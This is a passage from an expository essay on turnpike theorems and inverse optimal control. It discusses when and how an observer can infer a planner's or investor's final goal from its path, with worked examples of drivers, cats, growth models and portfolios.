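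Exact ties are rare outside such symmetrical cases, but near-ties can matter for a long time. Suppose a worker must move permanently to one of two towns. Town A pays a bonus of 10 on arrival and a wage of 1 at the start of each year. Town B pays no bonus but a wage of 1.5. Over an endless plan the two are equally good when the discount factor is 0.95, because B's extra 0.5 a year is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. Now compare two workers, one who values ending the plan in A at 100 and one who values ending it in B at 100.

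| Discount factor per year | Longest plan in which the two workers choose different towns |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27 years |
| 0.94 | 64 years |
| 0.949 | 117 years |
| 0.9499 | 163 years |
| 0.95 | no limit |
| 0.9501 | 168 years |
| 0.951 | 125 years |
| 0.96 | 93 years |

In longer plans, both workers move to A if the discount factor is below 0.95 and to B if it is above.

Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this pattern is general. They studied the turnpike integer, the shortest horizon at which the best first decision matches that of the endless plan. It is finite for every fixed discount factor, but in all except some special problems, it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches certain values, which they call a "taboo set". The final aim can therefore begin to influence decisions arbitrarily far from the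 horizon.

Only finitely many discount factors are exceptional. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how the discount factors divide into finitely many intervals, with the same policies staying optimal for the endless plan throughout each interval. In *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, Feinberg and He (2025) allow for terminal payoffs and show that the turnpike integer stays bounded on any closed interval that contains no exceptional values. For sufficiently impatient agents, it never exceeds the number of states. They also suggest shifting the discount factor slightly when a planner's calculation settles slowly.

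Each of these theorems concerns a single agent. A large turnpike integer means that the agent's finite plan starts differently from its endless plan, and two agents with different final aims could depart from the endless plan in the same way. The two workers do choose different towns, but their aims are visible very early only by coincidence. Raising the limit from 125 years to 168 requires a discount factor ten times closer to 0.95. An observer who doesn't know the agent's discount factor to three or four decimal places can't tell whether the coincidence has occurred.

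### Growth mixes that are equally good

Ties also arise in growth theory. Radner assumed that every production mix noticeably different from the turnpike's loses value, but the invented economy of steel and machines does not meet this condition. At the prices that go with its von Neumann path, a machine is worth the same as a unit of steel, and any stock that the planner can use in full gains 25 per cent a round, whether or not it has the turnpike mix. For example, 2.2 units of steel and one machine, worth 3.2, become three units of steel and one machine, worth 4.

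Economists call such a set of equally good mixes the von Neumann–McKenzie facet. *An Unbalanced Multi-industry Growth Model with Constant Returns* (Takahashi, 2010) describes it as a flat segment on the surface that represents the planner's payoff, with the steady state somewhere on it. McKenzie extended turnpike theory to this case in 1983. Losses of value force the planner onto the facet, but where on it the planner will be depends on how the stocks develop when nothing is idle.

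In the steel economy, small departures from the turnpike mix roughly quadruple every round, which hides the final aim. If the planner uses all of a stock with three units of steel per machine, it turns into a stock of only steel, from which the planner can make nothing. The shipbuilder can therefore depart noticeably from the mix only in the last few rounds, even though departing costs nothing at von Neumann prices.

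In other technologies, the mix of goods stays as it started. Suppose a planner starts with money to buy sheep and goats, both multiply by 1.25 each round, and neither can be exchanged for the other later. Every mixed herd then grows equally fast and keeps its proportions. The planner buys only the kind of animal needed on the last day. Whether all sheep or all goats, the herd grows at the greatest possible rate throughout, so it would never leave the turnpike under a theorem that measured only growth. But an observer could infer the final goal from the first purchase.

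Takahashi rules out such persistence in an infinite-horizon growth model by making assumptions about how much capital each industry uses. If the planner is patient enough, every optimal path then converges to the steady state, including paths that move along the facet. The model has no final goal, but the result implies that an observer would need to find out whether the technology allows a deviation to last. The existence of many equally good mixes is not enough to make a goal-dependent deviation persist.

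### Stocks that cost nothing to hold

A driver who pays only for effort, u², heads for the exit in a straight line. Starting from the middle, the path is

x(t) = gt/T

where g is the exit and T the horizon. However long the journey, the halfway gap between drivers with exits at +1 and −1 stays at 1, compared with 0.00009 in the original model with a horizon of 20.

The shipbuilder in the steel economy had no reason to set ship parts aside early, because steel left in production multiplied. In this case nothing multiplies, and rushing at the end costs more than working steadily. A planner would therefore make the same number of parts every year, and a visitor could count them from the first year.

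Pighin and Sakamoto (2020), in *The Turnpike with Lack of Observability*, study linear-quadratic problems in which the running cost omits only part of the state and the agent must bring the whole state to a set end point. They assume that the omitted part would stand still if left alone. The actions and the rest of the state then stay exponentially close to constant values in the middle of the plan, while the omitted part moves towards its target in a straight line, apart from an exponentially small error.

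Their example is an object whose speed and acceleration are penalized but whose position is not. Suppose two carts start at rest at position 0 and must be at rest at +1 and −1 after 20 units of time. After a brief start, each travels at an almost constant speed of 1/18 until shortly before the end. They are about 0.45 apart at time 5 and exactly 1 apart at time 10. A longer plan would make it harder to tell the carts apart by velocity alone, since the difference between their velocities falls to about 0.01 when the plan lasts 200 units. But the difference falls only in inverse proportion to the plan's length, and an observer who records positions can see it add up over time.

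If the end state is free and carries no payoff, the ignored part of the state does not affect the agent's choices. Pighin and Sakamoto show that the ordinary turnpike result then holds for the actions and the part of the state that matters, provided the agent can stabilise that part. The straight line therefore appears only when the agent has a final aim and part of the state is ignored.

The stock also has to keep. Pighin and Sakamoto prove that the usual exponential turnpike survives, even with a fixed end point, if every mode the running cost ignores would grow or shrink by itself. Suppose the stock leaks, so that x′ = −ax + u, and only effort is costly. Early work is then partly wasted. The gap halfway between two agents with targets +1 and −1 is

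1/cosh(aT/2)

With a = 1 and T = 20 this is 0.00009 again. The best path is then the same as the original driver's, because a leak at rate 1 discourages early movement exactly as much as the x² term does. Over a forty-year plan, a leak of 3 per cent a year leaves a gap of 0.84 in year twenty, and a leak of 20 per cent a year leaves 0.04. An observer should therefore look for signs of the final goal in durable things that the agent has no other use for.

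Discounting also weakens this trace. If the stock doesn't leak but the agent discounts future effort at 3 per cent a year, the gap halfway through forty years is 0.71, compared with 1 without discounting. At 10 per cent it is 0.24. At ordinary discount rates, an observer can still see the aim decades ahead.

Two agents with the same aim can differ lastingly because they start in different states. The problems in *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* have no terminal payoff, and part of the state may be beyond the agent's control. An agent has a turnpike only if this part dies away or settles at a constant value, so the turnpike can depend on the starting state. For example, two drivers who both want to stay in the middle of the road will steer in opposite directions for the whole journey if one has a steady crosswind from the left and the other has one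 from the right. An observer who overlooked the wind might conclude that they were heading for different exits.

### Goals that affect the pace

A goal in the running payoff acts from the start. It need not move the turnpike, however, as Ramsey's theory of saving shows for an economy with one good. Let k be capital per worker and c consumption per worker. Output is k^(1/3), capital wears out at a rate δ of 5 per cent a year, and the planner discounts at a rate ρ of 3 per cent, so that

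k′ = k^(1/3) − δk − c

The planner's payoff at each moment is c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), or log c when θ = 1. The number θ is the curvature of the payoff. A planner with a high θ strongly dislikes having lean years and rich ones, and gives up a good deal of total consumption to make them more equal. The best path satisfies

c′/c = (r − δ − ρ)/θ

where r is the extra output from one more unit of capital, here (1/3)k^(−2/3). Consumption grows as long as capital earns more than enough to cover wear and impatience. On the turnpike it stands still, which requires r = δ + ρ = 0.08 and hence k = 8.5. The curvature θ doesn't appear in this condition, so planners with very different values of θ have the same destination.

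To find the pace, let y be the distance between capital and its turnpike value. For small y, the two equations combine into

y″ = ρy′ + my

with m = (1 − a)(δ + ρ)[(δ + ρ)/a − δ]/θ, where a is the exponent in the production function, here 1/3. This is the equation of the impatient driver with m in place of 1, so the distance shrinks at the rate

(√(ρ² + 4m) − ρ)/2

With the figures above, m is 0.0101/θ. The table uses this approximation to compare two planners who start with 10 per cent less capital than the turnpike requires.

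| | θ = 1 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital on the turnpike | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Consumption on the turnpike | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Consumption on the first day | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Time to close half the gap | 8.0 years | 18.5 years |
| Gap left after 20 years | 1.8% | 4.7% |

The planner with θ = 4 is reluctant to cut consumption now to have more later, and takes more than twice as long as the other planner to close half the gap. Their consumption differs by nearly 3 per cent on the first day, which a careful observer might find in the national accounts. The difference then fades as both economies approach the same turnpike. θ is therefore easiest to infer from the first years of a plan, unlike a final goal, which is easiest to infer from the last.

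An observer can infer the planner's attitude to time from the pace. As with the driver, the pace does not indicate what a planner with a finite horizon wants on the last day, but it helps to predict when that aim will begin to show. The influence of a final aim halves with every 5.9 years before the horizon when θ = 1, and with every 10.3 years when θ = 4.

Technology affects the pace too. If output is k^0.61 instead of k^(1/3), a planner with θ = 1 takes 18.5 years to close half the gap, the same as a planner with θ = 4 and the original technology. An observer who knew only the pace could not tell the two apart. Knowing the turnpike would be enough in this case, since capital there is worth 7.6 years of output in the economy with k^0.61 and only 4.2 in the other.

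Impatience, unlike curvature, changes the destination even when technology is constant. If the planner discounted at 5 per cent instead of 3, turnpike capital would fall from 8.5 to 6.1. Curvature also changes the destination once technology improves steadily. Takahashi points out that the effective discount factor in a growing economy combines impatience with population growth, technical progress and the curvature of the payoff. If progress makes each worker 1 per cent more effective every year, the return on capital must equal δ + ρ + 0.01θ in the long run, and capital per unit of effective labour settles at 7.1 with θ = 1 but at 4.6 with θ = 4. Future generations will be richer, so a planner who dislikes unequal consumption sees less reason to save for them.

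### Goals that affect the mix

With several goods, a running payoff can determine what an agent accumulates as well as how fast. In the economy of steel and machines, suppose the two planners consume something every round and discount by 20 per cent a round. The discount exactly offsets the 25 per cent growth the technology allows (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so they have no reason to grow or shrink their economies. One planner's people want only steel, and the other's want only machines. To supply one unit of steel for consumption each round, the first planner must produce 3.75 units of steel and 1.25 machines, and put the rest back into production. To supply one machine, the second must produce 2.5 of each. The first economy therefore makes three units of steel per machine and the second makes one, for as long as the plan lasts.

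When only the last day counted, the planners held these ratios only on that day. For the consuming planners, a crude industrial survey from any year of the plan would be enough to infer their goals, if the observer knew that both planners had the same technology.

That is a large assumption for real economies. Takahashi compares industries in the United States and Japan between 1970 and 2005 and finds that most of them grew, per head, at close to the rate of their own technical progress. A country's factories may therefore outgrow its farms because their technology improved faster, even if its people have no special preference for manufactured goods.

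## Inference from a path: what can be recovered, and how early

Suppose an observer has a perfect record of everything an agent did and knows that the agent was optimising. If only one goal fits the record, the goal is identifiable. If several fit, better measurement cannot tell them apart. Even when a goal is identifiable, an observer may still be unable to infer it in practice if doing so requires very precise data or data from very late in the plan.

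Control theorists use the term "inverse optimal control" for inferring a payoff from optimal behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed this problem for quadratic costs in 1964, and economists face it when they try to infer investors' preferences from their portfolios.

### Different goals, identical behaviour

Three cats are in a garden, and each has two chances before midnight to go through the cat flap. The first cares only about being indoors at midnight, which is worth 1. The second doesn't care where it is at midnight, but it gains 1 each time it comes in and loses 1 each time it goes out. The third gains 1 for being outdoors at midnight, but it also gains 2 each time it comes in and loses 2 each time it goes out.

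| What the cat does | First cat | Second cat | Third cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out both times | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays out, then comes in | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Comes in, then stays in | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Comes in, then goes out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third cat's totals are always one higher than the others', so all three rank the options the same way and behave alike. The first and third have opposite final aims, but an observer could not tell which is which from a record of these choices, however long.

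Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how general the problem is. Their agents choose partly at random and take better actions more often. An observer learns more from such agents than from perfect optimisers, because the frequencies show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. (A perfect optimiser reveals only which action is best, and a payoff of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all.) Let π_t(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at time t, λ the amount of randomness, and γ the discount factor. The observed behaviour is then optimal for the running payoff

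f(t, s, a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v(t, s) − γ E[v(t+1, s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and v(t, s) is the value of being in state s at time t. The observer can fill in v with any numbers. At the horizon v is simply the terminal payoff, so every terminal payoff, however odd, has some running payoff that goes with it and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

This formula allows running payoffs to change from one step to the next, which many observers would consider far-fetched. Cao and colleagues prove that if the running payoff stays the same over time, an observer can determine it uniquely, up to an added constant, under three further conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state by one step before the horizon, its possible sequences of actions must differ enough in how much time they spend in each state, and the observer must already know the terminal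 payoff.

The cats meet the first two conditions, and their feelings about the door never change. An observer who knew that a cat was indifferent about midnight could therefore work out how it felt about the door. But the third condition assumes what an observer looking for a final aim is trying to find out, and the cats show that the theorem fails without that condition.

Knowing the running payoff instead works better. Suppose λ = 1 and the observer knows that the first cat doesn't care about the door. At its last chance, the cat chooses to be indoors 73 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the odds, 0.73 to 0.27, is 1, which is the value the cat places on being indoors at midnight. At its first chance, it comes in half the time however much it values being indoors at midnight, because it can still change its mind, so only the last choice carries any information about its final aim.

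Another remedy is to watch the same agent under different conditions. For plans without an end, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determines the running payoff up to a constant. If each step of delay halved the value of everything, the first cat would still come in half the time at its first chance, but the second would come in 62 per cent of the time and the third 73 per cent. The second and third cats gain something at the door itself, so the discounting gives them a reason to hurry.

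Both remedies need frequencies, and an observer can estimate frequencies only by watching the same plan many times. That is possible with a cat that faces the flap every night, but not with a country that runs its forty-year plan once.

### What the control rule reveals

The same trade between running and terminal payoffs is possible when an agent can vary its actions smoothly. Suppose an agent pushes a cart with position p and velocity v, and we add 2pv to the agent's running cost. Since 2pv is the rate at which p² changes, the additions total p² at the end minus p² at the start, whatever the agent does. If we also subtract p² from the terminal cost, the total cost of every plan falls by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

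*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) proves that such a trade exists whenever an agent has fewer controls than state variables. If the running cost penalises every departure from the preferred state, a small enough trade also keeps all the costs legitimate, so the observer cannot rule it out.

Researchers in this field usually get round the difficulty by tying the terminal payoff to something else:

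- Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, set the terminal cost to zero and fix the cost of effort. The weights on the state are then unique, given the agent's whole control rule over a horizon with at least two more time points than there are state variables.
- Zhang and Ringh (2022), in *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems*, score the final state by the same weights as every other state. They allow noisy records and trials of different lengths, provided that the observer knows the longest possible length, and prove that their estimate approaches the truth as trials accumulate.
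- Yu and Ni let the terminal weights be any known multiple of the running weights.

These results show that an observer can infer an agent's intermediate goals, but they assume how those goals relate to its final goal. An observer who suspects an unusual final goal therefore cannot rely on their guarantees.

Even with the running payoff known, the deadline causes trouble. Take again the driver who dislikes leaving the middle of the road and must reach an exit at distance g by time T. We can rewrite the driver's path as

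x(t) = x₀ cosh t + (g/sinh T − x₀ coth T) sinh t

where coth T is cosh T divided by sinh T. The exit and the deadline enter only through the bracket, which is a single number, the driver's initial sideways speed. A driver who starts in the middle and must be one unit to the right at time 20 therefore follows exactly the same path up to that time as one who must be about 2.7 units to the right at time 21. A perfect record of this journey, short of its end, gives the side of the exit but cannot separate a near exit soon from a far exit later. Journeys from two different starting points would separate them in principle, because x₀ also multiplies coth T. But coth 20 differs from 1 by about 8 billionths of a billionth.

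Yu and Ni's problem is harder in another respect, because their observer doesn't know how the system responds to the agent either. The state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu, and the best action is u = −K(t)x, where the matrix K(t) is the agent's control rule at time t. If K never changed, the action would always be the same multiple of the state, and the observer could not tell how much of the motion came from the state itself (A) and how much from the action (B). In a plan that ends, K does change, because the terminal condition alters the best response to a given state as the horizon approaches.

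Yu and Ni prove that an observer can then recover both the dynamics and the costs from a perfect record, under four conditions besides the known multiple. The starting states must span every direction. K must vary enough to involve every control separately. No two sets of weights may imply the same K. And the observer must fix the overall scale of the costs, since doubling every weight doesn't change the agent's choices.

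They tested a version of their method on a simulated pair of masses joined by springs, with measurement errors of about 3 per cent of the signal's typical size (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels). The median error in the cost weights was 0.0635 with 30 recorded journeys and 0.0163 with 1,000. The error therefore fell by a factor of 3.9, whereas averaging independent errors would reduce it by a factor of 5.8. Two things made the task easier: the program assumed that the weights had no cross terms, and it was given the correct total of the state weights.

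A more important limit here is that each journey lasted 1.5 seconds, while the slower swing of the springs on their own takes about five seconds. The agent had no time to settle on anything like a turnpike, so the experiment in effect recovered goals from a closing phase.

What would happen over a long plan with a record that stops early? Yu and Ni do not pose the question, but their equations answer it for the driver model. With no exit to reach and no terminal payoff, the driver's rule is

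K(t) = tanh(T − t)

where tanh is sinh divided by cosh. This is 0 at the end, 0.76 one unit before, 0.96 two units before and 0.9999 five units before. Yu and Ni measure the variation in K by its squared distance from its own average, added up over the record. For a journey of 20 units this comes to 0.36. If the record stops five units before the end, it comes to about 2 billionths. By inference, then, the variation that makes the problem solvable comes almost entirely from the closing phase, and an observer who stops watching before it has practically lost the ability to separate the road from the driver. The loss is so steep because the rule approaches its steady value at twice the usual decay rate, like the differences in curvature that Huang and Song studied.

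One of Yu and Ni's simulations is consistent with this. On a different system with a horizon of two seconds, they estimated the costs from the full record and then from only the first ten samples, which cover less than a tenth of a second. The mean cost error rose from 0.047 to 0.658, while the error in the dynamics, still estimated from the longer record, barely changed. The comparison does not show how much of the harm came from the record being early and how much from its being short, and it also used twelve journeys instead of sixteen. Where K varies too little, Yu and Ni suggest combining journeys with different horizons or terminal weights. To infer final aims this way, an observer would need to see the same agent under several deadlines, including at least one that is near.

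### How long before the end

Now give the observer every advantage except perfect instruments. They know the driver's running costs, the deadline and the two possible exits, at +1 and −1, and have only to decide between them. Late in a long journey the two paths are

2e^(−(T−t))

apart. The observer sees the driver's position through white noise of size σ, which means that errors at different moments are unrelated and that the average error over one unit of time has a standard deviation of σ. Over four units, the average error is half as large.

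The best test gives each reading a weight proportional to the gap expected at that moment. The number of standard deviations z by which it separates the two exits at time t follows from adding up the squared gaps so far:

z² = (1/σ²) × ∫ [2e^(−(T−s))]² ds = (2/σ²) e^(−2(T−t))

The integral runs over all earlier times s. Solving for the time left gives the detection lead, which is how long before the horizon the observer can tell the two aims apart:

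T − t = ln(√2 / (zσ))

With σ = 0.01 and z = 3, this is about 3.9 units of time. It does not depend on the total length of the journey, so the observer has to wait until about four-fifths of the way through a journey of 20 units, and until 98 per cent of the way through one of 200.

| Size of the noise, σ | Detection lead at z = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 |

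Each tenfold gain in precision adds only 2.3 units to the lead. To tell the exits apart ten units before the end, the observer would need σ to be about 0.00002. A threshold of three standard deviations is not especially strict here, because an observer who picks whichever exit fits better would still be wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Cutting this to about 0.1 per cent requires z = 6, which shortens the lead by 0.7 units.

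Precision improves only with the square root of the number of agents observed pursuing the same aim, so watching a hundred agents improves it tenfold. Increasing the number of recorded journeys from 30 to 1,000, as in Yu and Ni's test with two masses, would extend the observer's lead by less than two units.

Old records add little information about the exit. At any moment, about 86 per cent (1 − e^(−2)) of the information gathered so far comes from the latest unit of time, and 98 per cent from the latest two. In most statistical problems, by contrast, watching for twice as long gives an observer about twice as much evidence. Early records still help a real observer learn where the agent settles and how fast it corrects its course, and so which small movement to look for at the end.

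For an agent whose deviation is D at the end and fades at the decay rate ν, the lead becomes

(1/ν) × ln(D / (zσ√(2ν)))

Slow agents therefore give an observer much more warning. With σ = 0.01 and z = 3, the driver who discounts at r = 1 has a decay rate of 1.618, and the lead shrinks to 2.2 units. The driver with a hundredfold penalty on speed has a decay rate of 0.1, and on a long enough journey the lead is about 50 units.

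Perfect instruments would not remove the limit if the agent's own movements were unsteady. Suppose gusts of wind push the car sideways by about 0.01 over a unit of time, and the driver keeps correcting with the rule that would be best on a windless road. An observer who measures the position exactly still has to separate the effects of steering from those of wind. The same calculation, using the gap in steering instead of the gap in position, gives a lead of about 4.5 units.

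A perfect optimiser with a clear best action reveals nothing about its final goal until the last few steps. If an agent instead chooses from a list with some randomness, like those of Cao and colleagues, its final goal affects the probabilities at every step, because even a tiny difference in value changes them slightly. In practice this rarely helps an observer. If the goal adds 0.01λ to the value of one of two otherwise equal options, the agent takes that option 50.25 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split at three standard deviations takes about 360,000 choices in the same situation.

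### Agents that keep replanning

The agents discussed so far make one plan and carry it out. Many engineering controllers instead plan a fixed distance ahead, take only the first action and then plan again, so their horizon moves with them. An observer sees only the first action of each plan and never sees a plan completed.

Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out what such a series can reveal. When costs are quadratic and the planning distance is fixed, the first action u always depends on the state x through the same rule, u = Mx + b. With n state variables and m controls, M and b together hold m(n + 1) numbers, so an observer can recover at most that many unknown features of the goal. With one state variable and one control, the rule is a straight line with a slope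 and an intercept, so no number of observations can determine three unknown features.

Further observations often add no information. Jin and colleagues prove that a new observation is redundant if its state lies on the line, plane or larger flat space through the states already seen. When only the linear terms of the cost are unknown, the first exact observation already provides all the available information. This suggests that an observer would learn little more from watching a replanning agent that has settled on its turnpike, because the agent no longer visits new states. The observer would learn more if a disturbance pushed the agent off course.

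An inferred goal that is only roughly right may still be good enough for forecasting. By the same theorem, every goal that fits the observed actions also predicts the agent's actions correctly throughout that flat space, even if the goal is wrong, and outside it the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. In one simulation, Jin and colleagues inferred a cost matrix from eight noiseless actions of an agent that planned ten steps ahead. The matrix had three unknown entries, one more than their own limit for this system, so the data could not single it out, and their estimate was off by about 11 per cent. They then used the estimate to predict what the agent would do in unseen states if it planned only four steps ahead. The average error was 0.16, against 0.70 for a method that copied the observed rule without inferring any goal. When the agent planned two steps ahead, the errors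 were 0.38 and 1.86.

Jin and colleagues score the last state of each plan like all the others, so their agents have no separate final aim. The driver model shows what one would do. Suppose a driver always plans to reach an exit at distance g exactly T units from now, and replans continuously. This driver never gets there, but comes to rest at

g / cosh T

from the middle and stays. Two such drivers with exits at +1 and −1 end up 0.027 apart if they plan 5 units ahead, and 0.00018 apart if they plan 10 ahead.

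The gap persists without growing, so evidence builds up for as long as the observer keeps watching. With σ = 0.01 and z = 3, telling the drivers apart takes about 1.2 units of time when they plan 5 units ahead and about 27,000 when they plan 10 units ahead. The observer must also know exactly where the driver would like to be along the way. A driver with no exit in mind who prefers to travel slightly to the right of the middle would settle in the same place, so the observer could not distinguish the two by their settled behaviour.

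### Agents that ignore small savings

All these leads depend on the agent optimising well enough to produce the deviation. An agent following the simple strategy of Trélat and Zuazua does not produce it, because it stays exactly on the turnpike until, for instance, one unit before the end, whatever its final state.

In the driver model, leaving that late raises the cost of reaching the exit by 31 per cent, while leaving five units before the end raises it by only 0.009 per cent. In general, if a driver in the middle stays there until s units before the end, the cost exceeds the minimum by a fraction coth s − 1, which is close to 2e^(−2s). An agent that ignores cost reductions below 1 per cent can therefore stay exactly in the middle until 2.6 units before the end, and one that ignores reductions below 0.1 per cent can stay there until 3.8 units before the end.

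An observer with σ = 0.01 and z = 3 would notice a perfect optimiser at 3.9 units. Putting the detection lead into the formula for the extra cost shows how closely the two are related. An agent that stays in the middle until the moment when the observer could have identified its aim pays extra by a fraction of about

z²σ²

which is 0.09 per cent here. With instruments ten times better, the lead rises to 6.2 units, but the agent has to care about savings of 0.0009 per cent to leave anything for those instruments to find. Every tenfold gain in the observer's precision thus relies on the agent's attending to savings a hundred times smaller. Few people or organisations plan to that standard, so in models like this one the agent's carelessness is likely to limit the observer before the instruments do. The same low price also limits what anyone can read from an agent that prefers not to be read.

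An agent's carelessness hides its final aim much less when that aim has a large effect early on. For example, a driver who minimizes only effort heads for the exit in a straight line. Staying in the middle until halfway would double the effort, which even a rather careless driver would notice.

An agent can also stay exactly on a turnpike and still reveal its goal, if different goals have different turnpikes. Trélat and Zuazua mention a standard way of moving a spacecraft between orbits, with a brief burn, a long coast without thrust and another brief burn. The coast is an exact turnpike because the engine is off. Since the coasting path has to meet the target orbit, an observer who tracks the craft after the first burn can often work out which orbit it is heading for long before the second.

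## Investors: reading a final aim from a portfolio

An investor who will cash in on a fixed date has a horizon and a terminal payoff, which economists call the utility of final wealth. Philip Dybvig and Chris Rogers showed that an observer can infer this utility from a single record of the investor's wealth. Both later worked on turnpike theorems for such investors, and these theorems suggest that an observer will struggle to infer the utility while the date is far away.

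The simplest market has a bond with a fixed interest rate and a stock with an uncertain return. Suppose the utility of final wealth x is x^(1−θ)/(1−θ), the same form that Ramsey's planner used for consumption. Economists call this power utility, and θ now measures aversion to risk. Such an investor keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock, at every date and every level of wealth:

share = (average extra return of the stock) / (θ × volatility²)

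If the stock returns 6 percentage points a year more than the bond on average, with a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor with θ = 2.5 holds 0.06/(2.5 × 0.04), or 60 per cent, in the stock. A more cautious investor with θ = 5 holds 30 per cent.

### Why distant needs fade

Many investors also have needs that matter mainly if they end up poor, such as a debt to repay. *Portfolio turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) proves that if an investor's utility resembles power utility at high wealth, their strategy approaches the power-utility strategy as the investment horizon lengthens. Guasoni and colleagues cover markets where investment opportunities change and some risks cannot be hedged.

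*Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (Bian and Zheng, 2014) quotes a 1992 explanation by the economists John Cox and Chi-fu Huang. When interest rates are positive, a promise to pay a limited amount in the distant future costs very little today. An investor can therefore cover any limited need cheaply and spend nearly all their money on payoffs with no upper limit. Their choice of investments then depends on how much they value extra wealth when already rich.

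The turnpike for investors is a portfolio, determined by their risk aversion at high wealth. Two investors with θ = 2.5 and θ = 5 never converge on the same portfolio, however distant their horizon, so an observer can tell them apart on any day. The influence of needs that matter only at low wealth fades as the horizon gets more distant.

### A required final sum

Suppose an investor with θ = 2.5 must end with at least F = 50 and cares only about the surplus above it. The best plan is to buy bonds that will grow to exactly 50, and then put the usual 60 per cent of the remaining wealth into the stock. With wealth W and T years left, the share in the stock is

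0.6 × (1 − F e^(−rT) / W)

where r is the interest rate. The table uses r = 3 per cent and W = 100.

| Years to the horizon | Set aside for the final sum | Share in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 59.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 58.5% |
| 40 | 15.1 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 43.5% |
| 10 | 37.0 | 37.8% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 30.0% |

The goal-dependent deviation is 9 percentage points forty years before the final date. It fades slowly with distance from that date because it decays at the interest rate. At 3 per cent, the sum that must be set aside halves for every 23 years of distance, and at 1 per cent it halves for every 69 years. Without interest, the sum would be equally visible at every distance. If the sum has to keep up with prices, the relevant rate is interest above inflation, which is usually lower.

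If an observer knows that the usual share is 60 per cent and can measure the actual share with a standard error of one percentage point, they would detect the required sum at three standard deviations about 77 years in advance. Measuring ten times as precisely would add another 77 years. The same improvement gave the driver's observer only 2.3 more time units, because the driver's deviation faded much faster.

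The table compares investors who have the same wealth and different horizons, as the theorems do, but a single investor's wealth changes over time. In the median run of this market, an investor who starts with 100 and forty years to go has about 300 with twenty years left and over 900 at the end. The required 50 therefore matters less and less, and the share in the stock rises from 51 to 57 per cent. In a market so bad that the surplus halves over the first thirty years, the share falls to 32 per cent. An investor's required sum may therefore be easiest to infer at the beginning or after a crash, whereas a driver's exit becomes easier to infer as the end approaches.

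Carelessness also obscures the final aim less here than it does on the road. An investor forty years from the horizon who ignored the required sum for a year would lose the equivalent of about 0.05 per cent of wealth. At ten years from the horizon the loss is about 0.4 per cent, which most people would want to avoid, and at a hundred years about 0.001 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice.

### Differences that fade even more slowly

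Interest rates move, and few utilities have the simple form of a required sum. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, allows for both. The theorems compare an investor who has a general utility with one who has power utility and a θ of at least 1. They find the wealth levels at which the two would value an extra unit equally, and use the gap between those levels to measure how different the utilities are. Let x be the power investor's level. If the gap grows no faster than x^b at high wealth, with b at least 0 and below 1, the difference between the two portfolios shrinks at least as fast as

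P(T)^(1−b)

where P(T) is today's price of a bond that pays 1 at the horizon.

For a required sum, the gap is always F, so b = 0 and the difference shrinks as fast as the bond price. The theorem doesn't cover a strict requirement, because it assumes a utility defined at every positive level of wealth, but the direct calculation above gives the same rate. If the gap grows like the square root of wealth, b is 0.5 and the difference takes twice as long to fade. An observer can look up the bond price in the market, but not b, which depends on the preferences the observer is trying to infer.

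When market conditions change, an investor's portfolio has two parts. One is what the investor would hold if current conditions lasted, and the other protects against changes such as a fall in interest rates. Yamamichi shows that both parts converge at the same rate, although the result for the second part covers a narrower class of markets. The difference between the two investors' wealth, valued at today's prices, also stays small throughout the plan. In the example with forty years to go, it is never worth more than about 30 out of 100, twice the cost of the bonds set aside.

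Group portfolios converge most slowly. Suppose a fund manager invests for two people with θ = 2.5 and θ = 3, and will divide the final wealth so that neither could gain without the other losing. As the horizon lengthens, the fund's portfolio approaches the one the less cautious person would choose. But Yamamichi's guaranteed rate is a sixth of the interest rate, or 0.5 per cent a year, so the more cautious person's influence may take 139 years to halve. If each person instead receives a fixed fraction of the final wealth, the guaranteed halving time is a little over 46 years. An observer of a pooled fund might therefore detect the influence of its more cautious members at almost any realistic horizon.

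### Investors who also spend

Most investors draw on their savings before the final date, and this can reverse the pattern. Dybvig, Rogers and Back concluded that there is no convergence when investors withdraw money for consumption. Suppose an investor lives off a portfolio of 100 and must spend at least 1 a year. The amount set aside to cover these minimums rises with the horizon, towards 33 at 3 per cent interest. The share in the stock is 55 per cent with ten years to go, 46 per cent with forty and 41 per cent with a hundred. The yearly minimum is part of the running payoff, and an observer can see its effect throughout a long plan.

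Bian and Zheng (2018), in *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model*, study investors who value both spending and final wealth, with a separate utility for each. They find that the stock holding may still settle on a constant share, but spending in general has no turnpike. Investors spend throughout the plan and may spend little at first, so the exact shape of the utility at low spending levels still matters.

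In two of their computed cases, a final aim has opposite effects. In both, the interest rate is 2 per cent and an investor's preferred stock holding, as a multiple of wealth, is 1/θ. An investor with a holding above 1 is borrowing to buy stock.

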